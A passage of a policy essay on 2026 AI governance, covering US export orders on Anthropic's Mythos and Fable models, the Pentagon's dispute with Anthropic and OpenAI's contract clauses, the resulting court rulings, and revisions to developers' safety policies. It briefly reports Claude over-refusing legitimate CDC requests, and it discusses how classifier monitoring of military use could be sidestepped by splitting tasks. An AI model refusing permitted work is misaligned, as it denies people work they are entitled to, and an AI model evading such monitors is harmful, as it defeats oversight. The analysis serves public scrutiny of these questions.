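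Later versions raise the same difficulty. An order on "Claude Mythos 5" would not literally cover Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offered in November. An order on "the Mythos models" would cover it, but Anthropic could sell its next model under another name. An order that names only Anthropic's models also leaves out its competitors' models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, yet the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

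Naming specific models has advantages in an emergency. Officials can write a name into a letter in an afternoon, and the recipient doesn't have to run tests to know the order applies to its product. These advantages matter less the longer a restriction lasts, because with each new release it is again unclear whether the restriction applies. A clause on successor models could help. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control based on technical parameters, so every developer would know what level of capability concerns the government.

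### The exemption and the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), dropped the licence requirement for providing Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

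Under the annex, Anthropic only had to check that an organisation was approved, and all its employees could then use the model regardless of nationality. But a list of approved organisations can't cover a product on general sale, so the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For several days nobody could use Fable 5, although some users had access to the version with fewer safeguards.

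Anthropic had chosen Glasswing's members, but under the letter the Commerce Department now decided which of them could have Mythos 5 without a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to alter the list "at any time".

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), used the same broad phrase as the original order, "the Mythos or Fable models". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic reported, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The order is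 harder to justify if the old safeguards were that strong.

By 30 June, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to only some of its previous users, a set of US organisations. The licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on access for other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. This may be why S&P Global (2026) described the restriction as "partially reversed" in July, while the tracking site Digital Policy Alert lists it as revoked. An informal arrangement like this is harder to examine than the order was because it has no published wording. An excluded partner has no clause to challenge, and outsiders can't tell when the arrangement changes.

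No court ruled on the government's power to issue the order. Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same multi-department review as licence applications. He added that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

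By the end of November, Anthropic was also offering Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, an Amazon cloud service for sensitive government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). An agency's account owner or administrator applies through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Any public-sector security team may apply, and admission depends on verification, whereas under Glasswing Anthropic had selected organisations whose failure would be catastrophic.

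| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Admission test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | Selection by Anthropic, for defensive use | Start of the programme |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more | Catastrophic harm from an attack, plus security requirements | Similar test, more industries |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public | None, but classifiers screen requests | Screening of requests replaces screening of users |
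| 9 June | Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners | Trusted status, for defensive use | New model, same programme |
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody | A licence for every foreign person | Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations in the annex | Approval by the Commerce Department | Government controls the list |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | The public | None, but a stricter classifier | General release resumes |
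| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 | US public-sector security teams | Application and verification | Teams apply instead of waiting for an invitation |

### OpenAI's approved partners

OpenAI adopted a similar list without receiving an export order. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown, evidently describing the same launch, says the developer had previewed the models' capabilities to the government, which then asked it to start with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

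These descriptions differ on whether the government could keep a company out. It could if it approved the partners. If OpenAI only shared their names, OpenAI still made the choice, though it may have hesitated to choose anyone officials would dislike.

An executive order of 2 June had invited such arrangements. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to identify "trusted partners" for early access. Ten days later, Anthropic's case showed developers what the government might do if they didn't cooperate. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler pointed to the tools BIS could use against companies that didn't follow the order's procedure.

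Anthropic split its model in two, so a novelist could use Fable 5 on 9 June while only approved defenders could use Mythos 5. OpenAI's list applied to the whole launch, so the novelist had to wait. Restricting the whole launch means classifiers have fewer users to screen in the first weeks, and it gives the developer time to find jailbreaks before the public does. It also denies ordinary users a product for reasons unrelated to their work, which creates strong pressure to end the restriction quickly.

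OpenAI presented its list as temporary from the beginning. It called the arrangement a "short-term step" towards broader availability "in the coming weeks", but did not tie that expansion to any test result or improvement in safeguards. Axios also reported that OpenAI considered the government reviews unsustainable. Anthropic did name a condition for releasing Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone, which is that safeguards must be strong and precise enough to prevent misuse. But Anthropic alone judges whether it has met that condition, and developers' safety thresholds generally have the same weakness.

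### Whether the wider access was erosion

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Admitting more defenders serves that purpose. By 2 June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and some of them later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July. Anthropic also announced each expansion and had described its plans for the Cyber Verification Program almost six months before the November offer. On these points, the growth of Glasswing looks like revision.

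The evidence on the risk is weaker. The number of flaws found shows that the model is useful, but it doesn't show that 200 organisations can keep it from intruders or dishonest employees. Anthropic's security requirements address that danger, but it didn't report how well the first 50 partners had met them. It also acknowledged that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the main bottleneck. If new members find flaws faster than anyone can fix them, there will be more known, unpatched flaws for a thief to steal. Anthropic responds that many partners also use the model to write patches.

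In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, keeping defenders from using Mythos protects nobody. But this argument needs more care, because if a developer measures danger against whatever is already available, its standard shifts as more capable models become available.

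The same problem appears in the scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its four criteria are how many kinds of attack a jailbreak enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, how hard it is to discover, and how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The last criterion allows the same gradual growth as letting a customer expand by 10% at a time. Each jailbreak could add little to what the latest public models offer, while those models become much better at finding flaws over several releases. Anthropic and its partners could guard against this by also comparing each model with what the public could use in April 2026, when the restriction began.

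Improved safeguards are a better reason for the release of Fable 5. Anthropic doubled the staff working on them in the month before launch. Its own teams, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break them. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The Amazon technique was narrower, but it appeared within three days of launch. Anthropic had predicted people would find some jailbreaks, and it could retrain the classifier when they did.

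Anthropic was under commercial pressure. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion. Sacks accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". But Anthropic had also annoyed customers by setting Fable 5's classifiers to block many legitimate requests and by requiring 30 days' retention of customer data. A company interested only in sales would not have taken these steps, though one that wanted to sell the model as soon as it could defend doing so might have.

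The widening categories of approved users deserve more attention than the numbers. "Organisations whose failure could harm 100 million people" excludes almost everyone, while "verified cyber defenders" could eventually include any business that looks after its own software. The November offer is much narrower than that because it is limited to US public-sector teams. But as the category grows, the limit depends more on how carefully Anthropic verifies applicants and monitors what they do than on who qualifies.

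Anthropic can still reverse any of these steps, as it showed in June when it shut off two models within hours. Reversing them does more harm as defenders come to rely on the models. Axios reported that the June shutdown had already set back the cyber capabilities of American allies, only three days after the launch.

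## Contract limits on military and intelligence use

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because it ran the model itself. It had no such control over the Claude models that the US military used on its own systems. Anthropic's restrictions on that use existed only in a contract, and in late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop them.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one. It let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance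 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

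Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and gave them three days to agree. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk if they refused, which would let the Pentagon exclude it from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

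Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

### Why assurances did not settle it

The Pentagon's spokesman had said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the bans on these two uses would have barely restricted what it wanted to do at the time. The dispute was about how broadly the Pentagon claimed it could use the AI.

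At the end of June, a court released emails in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, Emil Michael, argued over whether the law was a sufficient limit on the Pentagon's use of AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic*). In one email that the district court describes, Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei wrote that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", so even honest officials who obeyed every law could do things Anthropic objected to.

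Amodei made a different argument about weapons. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and he told Michael that the proposed limits came from how "these particular models behave". This objection applied to the models of early 2026 and would lose force if later ones became reliable enough.

The Pentagon's assurance about surveillance also depended on what officials meant by the word. US agencies may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said that letting AI analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous non-lawyers who consulted an expert in national-security law, adds that the government uses "mass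 domestic surveillance" to mean searching its databases in bulk, and has milder terms for collecting the data in them. An official could therefore sincerely call mass surveillance illegal while the department kept the right to analyse whatever it had bought.

Suppose a military unit buys commercial records to check whether foreign agents are approaching its staff. The next year it has a model search the records of the staff's relatives, and the year after that it adds everyone who lives near the base. If the unit bought the records lawfully, none of these steps would necessarily breach a contract for "all lawful uses". Officials who said in the first year that they had no interest in mass surveillance may have been sincere.

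### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that once it acquires a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate how it conducts operations (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). In harsher terms, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military and said the country's elected leader and its people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the fate of the armed forces.

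This argument is serious because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier brought its own list of forbidden uses, commanders would have to follow a different set of rules for each one, none of them passed by a legislature, and a future company might have worse reasons than Anthropic's for refusing. Amodei conceded the general principle when he said in his statement of 26 February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

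Michael also objected to how the limits would work in practice. In a court declaration, he said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. This offered some flexibility, but a commander under missile attack can't wait for a vendor to answer a call. An absolute ban would have been easier to plan around, but it would have allowed no exceptions, even in an emergency. Officials also thought it impractical to negotiate individual uses in advance.

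The third concern was reliability. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But the episode showed that a vendor's safeguards can interrupt legitimate government work. In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael went much further, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from that claim. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and replacing the model requires the Pentagon's approval.

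Michael also complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The evidence was a remark that one unnamed executive made to a software vendor, and Amodei had already confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The democratic argument is more convincing against a company that tries to direct the armed forces than against one that declines to sell them something. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said it had many to choose from. A refusal would come closer to a veto if the military depended on Claude and had no substitute. The military did depend on Claude to some extent, since *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report from 4 March that it was using Claude in the war against Iran.

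Legislators don't write all the rules that determine what is lawful. Astral Codex Ten found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons, only Pentagon policy. A contract that allows the Pentagon every lawful use therefore lets it set some of its own limits.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI published several clauses of the agreement the next day and added two more on 2 March. Only one of these clauses cites a dated text.

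| Subject | Published wording, in summary | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols | Moving |
| Autonomous weapons | The system may not independently direct them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Moving |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The system may not take over decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | Moving |
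| Testing of autonomous systems | Rigorous testing before deployment, under Directive 3000.09 | Dated 25 January 2023 |
| Private information in intelligence work | Compliance with the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, an executive order and applicable directives | Named texts without a version date |
| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Moves with those texts |
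| Domestic law enforcement | None, except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law permit | Moving |
| Domestic surveillance, added 2 March | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with bought data | A stated ban, but "consistent with applicable laws" |

The contract's clause on high-stakes decisions is narrower than the promise it is meant to support. One of OpenAI's red lines is that nobody may use its technology for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. But the clause bars the model from deciding alone only when some rule already requires a person's approval.

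Even if the contract preserved all of Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2023, that would not ban autonomous weapons. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Astral Codex Ten notes that it doesn't define "appropriate", which the government has called a flexible term. The Pentagon would still decide how much human judgment each weapon needed.

The intelligence clause names the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Congress can amend both statutes, and citing them by year doesn't fix their contents. The clause also cites Executive Order 12333, which a president can change without Congress. According to Nolan, Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, objected that this order already lets agencies collect communications abroad and keep any Americans' messages they pick up in the process.

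The language of 2 March is the strongest part of the contract. It says that the Pentagon understands the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. This largely answers Jain's worry about data brokers. Nolan's article appeared the same day and discusses only the original terms. The clause would apply to the unit that bought records to protect its staff when it began searching the records of staff members' relatives, if not before.

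The word "deliberate" still leaves a gap. According to Astral Codex Ten, the law lets agencies keep Americans' communications that they collect incidentally while looking for foreign ones. If an analyst uses the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts in those communications, the analyst may learn a lot about Americans whom nobody set out to monitor.

OpenAI excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, but military commands outside those agencies can do similar work. Any list of named users has this weakness. Nolan describes two bodies of US law, Title 10 for military operations and Title 50 for intelligence gathering and covert action, and reports that legal scholars find the line between them increasingly blurred. A command that analyses foreign communications to support an operation could use OpenAI's models for work that the company meant to stop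 the intelligence agencies from doing with them. The domestic-surveillance clause would still apply to the command.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI says these clauses hold the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when it signed. Its head of national-security partnerships said the company intended "all lawful use" to mean lawful at the time of signing, according to Astral Codex Ten. The post calls this a highly non-standard reading, and the expert its writers consulted agreed. The general permission refers to "applicable law" without a date, and the writers believe later clauses would not automatically override it. Jain likewise told Nolan that "nothing in what they've released" would stop the Pentagon from changing its policies.

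OpenAI's account of its own intention is weak evidence of what the Pentagon agreed to. In his January memorandum, Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" without tying the phrase to a date. The Pentagon had just rejected a supplier over this demand, so it is unlikely to have given up the benefit of future changes in the law without saying so. OpenAI's reading could still be right, because a court may consider what both parties intended when a contract is ambiguous, and OpenAI has published only part of the text. The parties could have prevented the argument by giving a date for each law in the contract.

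Suppose that in 2028 Congress lets the military search certain American records without a court order. The contract would still forbid such searches under OpenAI's reading, because the law did in 2026, but the intelligence clause would now permit them under the critics' reading. The March language might still forbid them, unless a court decided that "consistent with applicable laws" allowed searches under the new law.

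A contract that holds the Pentagon to the law as it stood in 2026 would protect only against later loosening, and Astral Codex Ten argues that the 2026 law already permits autonomous weapons. If Congress tightened the law, the Pentagon would have to comply whether or not the contract mentioned it.

The published clauses also don't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. That leaves cancellation as its only remedy, and OpenAI has seen how the government treated the last supplier that refused its terms. The company would probably tolerate many small expansions in use before canceling over one of them.

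### What a supplier can see in classified work

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's two bans. Claude Gov included software that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the requests, and the software could not block anything. Judge Lin called the restrictions "a purely contractual limit".

OpenAI claims its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, because it doesn't rely mainly on a usage policy. The company runs its models only in the cloud, controls the classifiers that screen requests and answers, and has security-cleared staff working with the government.

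OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment keeps its models out of fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device itself. A drone does need an onboard model if it must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link. But Astral Codex Ten points out that a model in a data centre could steer a drone that has a working connection, and human pilots already fly drones remotely. Cloud deployment is more useful for monitoring, because every request passes through software OpenAI controls. The company can notice a sudden rise in traffic or a new kind of request, but it can't see what the military does with the answers.

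Classifiers can examine the content of each request, so they might flag a file of American names and addresses or an instruction to choose a target. A satellite image with a request to count the vehicles in it is much harder to classify, because it could come from an officer planning either an air strike or a relief convoy. A classifier also can't detect whether a human reviews the model's recommendation before anyone acts on it, and the ban on autonomous weapons depends on that review. And the Pentagon could do the sensitive step in other software and send the model only the harmless parts.

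It is also unclear which requests OpenAI may block. The company says it has full control over its safeguards, but the Pentagon has insisted that suppliers may not restrict lawful use. Astral Codex Ten asks how both can be true and whether OpenAI's classifiers would block a lawful request that crossed one of the company's red lines. If they would, they are a stronger limit than the contract. If they block only unlawful uses, they help detect violations but add no new restriction.

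Cleared staff could supply the context that classifiers lack. An engineer working beside a military unit may learn why it wants the vehicles counted and whether anyone checks the result. But a clearance doesn't give access to every secret programme, and the expert Astral Codex Ten consulted doubted that the Pentagon would meaningfully involve OpenAI's staff in sensitive work. Staff who did see a violation could not describe it publicly, and perhaps not even to colleagues without clearance. They also know that the Pentagon held an Anthropic executive's question about one operation against the whole company.

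OpenAI is therefore probably right that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. Its claim to have better guarantees is less convincing when it comes to the wording, because most of OpenAI's clauses depend on what the law allows and Anthropic's two bans did not.

The terms for other suppliers are harder to compare. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised the concerns Anthropic did, and his January memorandum requires the "any lawful use" term in all their contracts. OpenAI asked the government to offer every developer the same terms OpenAI had received. Even if the government agreed, a developer without OpenAI's cloud arrangement and classifiers would have fewer ways to check compliance with those terms.

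The Pentagon was more willing to accept written limits than Hegseth made it sound. On 2 March it agreed to OpenAI's explicit clause on domestic surveillance. Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation of Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, saying "we are very close here". Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic, two days earlier, as an unacceptable threat to national security.

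### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. It won one case and lost the other.

The case in San Francisco concerned Section 3252, a law that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that this definition covers covert acts, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. She found that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the law, that he and Trump had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the government had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. Any one of these findings would have supported her order, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had violated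 the separation of powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

Her order blocks the wider boycott but doesn't entitle Anthropic to a military contract. The Pentagon can still replace Claude with another model, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

The case in Washington concerned Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and covers those who may "otherwise manipulate" a product as well as those who sabotage it. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private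 company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the law concerns what a supplier does to a product's function, not the supplier's motives. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail, Defense News reported. At the hearing, Rao had called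 Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

| Government measure | Ruling | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Unlawful, district court | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Unlawful, district court | Blocked |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Unlawful, district court | Set aside |
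| Designation under Section 4713 | Lawful, D.C. Circuit | The Pentagon may remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The rulings are compatible in practice. A contractor may use Claude for its commercial customers but not for its Pentagon work, and other agencies may buy Claude. The two courts also interpreted different laws, and the Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco court's conclusions.

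The two rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did without a wish to punish Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's retaliation claim. Lin's finding covered the Section 3252 designation, which Hegseth issued on the same day as the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. That makes it difficult to explain the difference by saying that the broad boycott was a punishment but the narrower exclusion had an adequate reason of its own.

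The D.C. Circuit's reasoning matters for any supplier that wants to enforce its limits by technical means. Anthropic's two bans were contract terms that it had no way to enforce, but the majority relied on the restrictions that the company trains into Claude. OpenAI's classifiers can also stop a model from performing a task. This poses little risk to OpenAI while it and the Pentagon agree on which tasks the contract excludes. If they disagree, the Pentagon could argue that a classifier update manipulates the product, and Katsas deferred to the department's fear of losing functions that it "deems contractually authorized". A limit that exists only in the contract avoids this risk, but the supplier may never learn that the military's use has gone beyond it.

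Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Section 4713 designation stays in force unless the court overturns it or the Pentagon withdraws it.

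## Company policies that the company can rewrite

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company put into effect a new version of its safety policy that dropped the earlier commitment to pause development. Anthropic could change this policy on its own, whereas the Pentagon needed Anthropic's agreement to change the contract.

A company can adopt a limit on itself most easily when it is far from reaching that limit. Suppose a pledge to stop at some dangerous capability earns a developer 3 units of trust from customers, staff and regulators, and stopping would lose it 10 units. If the developer sees a 10% chance of ever reaching that capability, the pledge has an expected loss of 1 and is worth making. Once a model reaches the capability, keeping the pledge means losing the full 10, while rewriting it means losing only the 3 units of trust, unless people resent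 the reversal more than they valued the promise. The developer may have been sincere both when it made the pledge and when it rewrote it. After the rewrite, anyone who checks the developer's conduct against the current policy will find that it complies.

### Three pledges and what replaced them

Since 2024, three leading developers have removed a published limit on themselves or their customers.

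| Policy and date of change | Old limit | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No use of the service to harm oneself or others, with weapons as an example |
| Google's AI Principles, February 2025 | No technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | Human oversight and due diligence, in line with international law and human rights |
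| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | A safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and commitments that depend on competitors |

OpenAI's old policy excluded military customers as well as harmful uses. On a plain reading, an army could not use the models even to plan food deliveries. The new wording allows that and much more, as long as the army doesn't use the service to develop weapons or hurt anyone. OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also argued that some national-security projects fit its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf objected in The Intercept, which reported the deletion of the military ban, that the old policy had clearly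 ruled out military work, while the new one stressed flexibility and compliance with the law.

Readability can't explain why OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, since few rules are easier to remember. The second reason is better, but it would have justified only an exception for defensive cybersecurity. The deletion also changed the baseline for later decisions. When OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract in 2026, the obvious comparison was with Anthropic's terms, although OpenAI had gone from banning military use in 2023 to allowing almost any lawful military use.

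Google made its pledges in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage. When the company removed them, Google executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch replied that Google's unilateral decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for binding law. The surveillance pledge had always been loose because it depended on international norms, which can change. The weapons pledge was firmer because a critic could show that a contract for guiding missiles broke it. Under the new wording, Google could defend the same contract by showing that it had weighed the risks and kept people in charge.

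Anthropic gave up the most specific promise. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards it required.

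Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans and includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

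The decision to pause used to depend on a model's dangers and safeguards, but under the new commitment it also depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. The same dangers and safeguards could therefore require a pause in a year when Anthropic was well ahead, but not in a year when it was level with its rivals. Outsiders may learn more from the risk reports and external reviews than they did from the old policy, but a company can describe a danger accurately without pausing.

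Anthropic's defenders and critics disagree about how firm the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version on LessWrong, conceded that people could easily think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and accepted that the company was responsible for that impression. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him this more than a dozen times and had invited him to hold the company to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other developer should make one if Anthropic couldn't.

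Anthropic announced the change and published a changelog going back to 2023, so anyone can compare the versions. Readers need to check it often, because version 3.1 took effect on 2 April and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI kept its equivalent limit and then reached it. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. In April 2025, the company replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Both versions cover zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

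| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical cyber capability | Finding and exploiting zero-days "across all software projects" without human help, or carrying out novel attacks from a broad goal | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Developing a Critical model | Only with safeguards that bring the risk down to high or below | Halt until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
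| Releasing a model | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to medium or below | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Left to other policies |

The first change made the limit stricter. Part of the 2023 definition required that a model be able to break all software. No evaluator could show that, so a developer could have argued almost indefinitely that its model didn't qualify. Most of the other changes gave OpenAI more discretion. It dropped persuasion because the risk didn't meet its new definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this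 unconvincing and pointed to the old Critical level, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

OpenAI's 2025 version keeps some of the reference points fixed. It compares the help a model gives someone trying to make biological weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, it must confirm the rival's release, announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and find that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Anthropic's appendix on competitors raises the same problem, which is that each company could lower its safeguards a little after the other did, and each step could look small compared with the last.

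### What happened when Astra reached it

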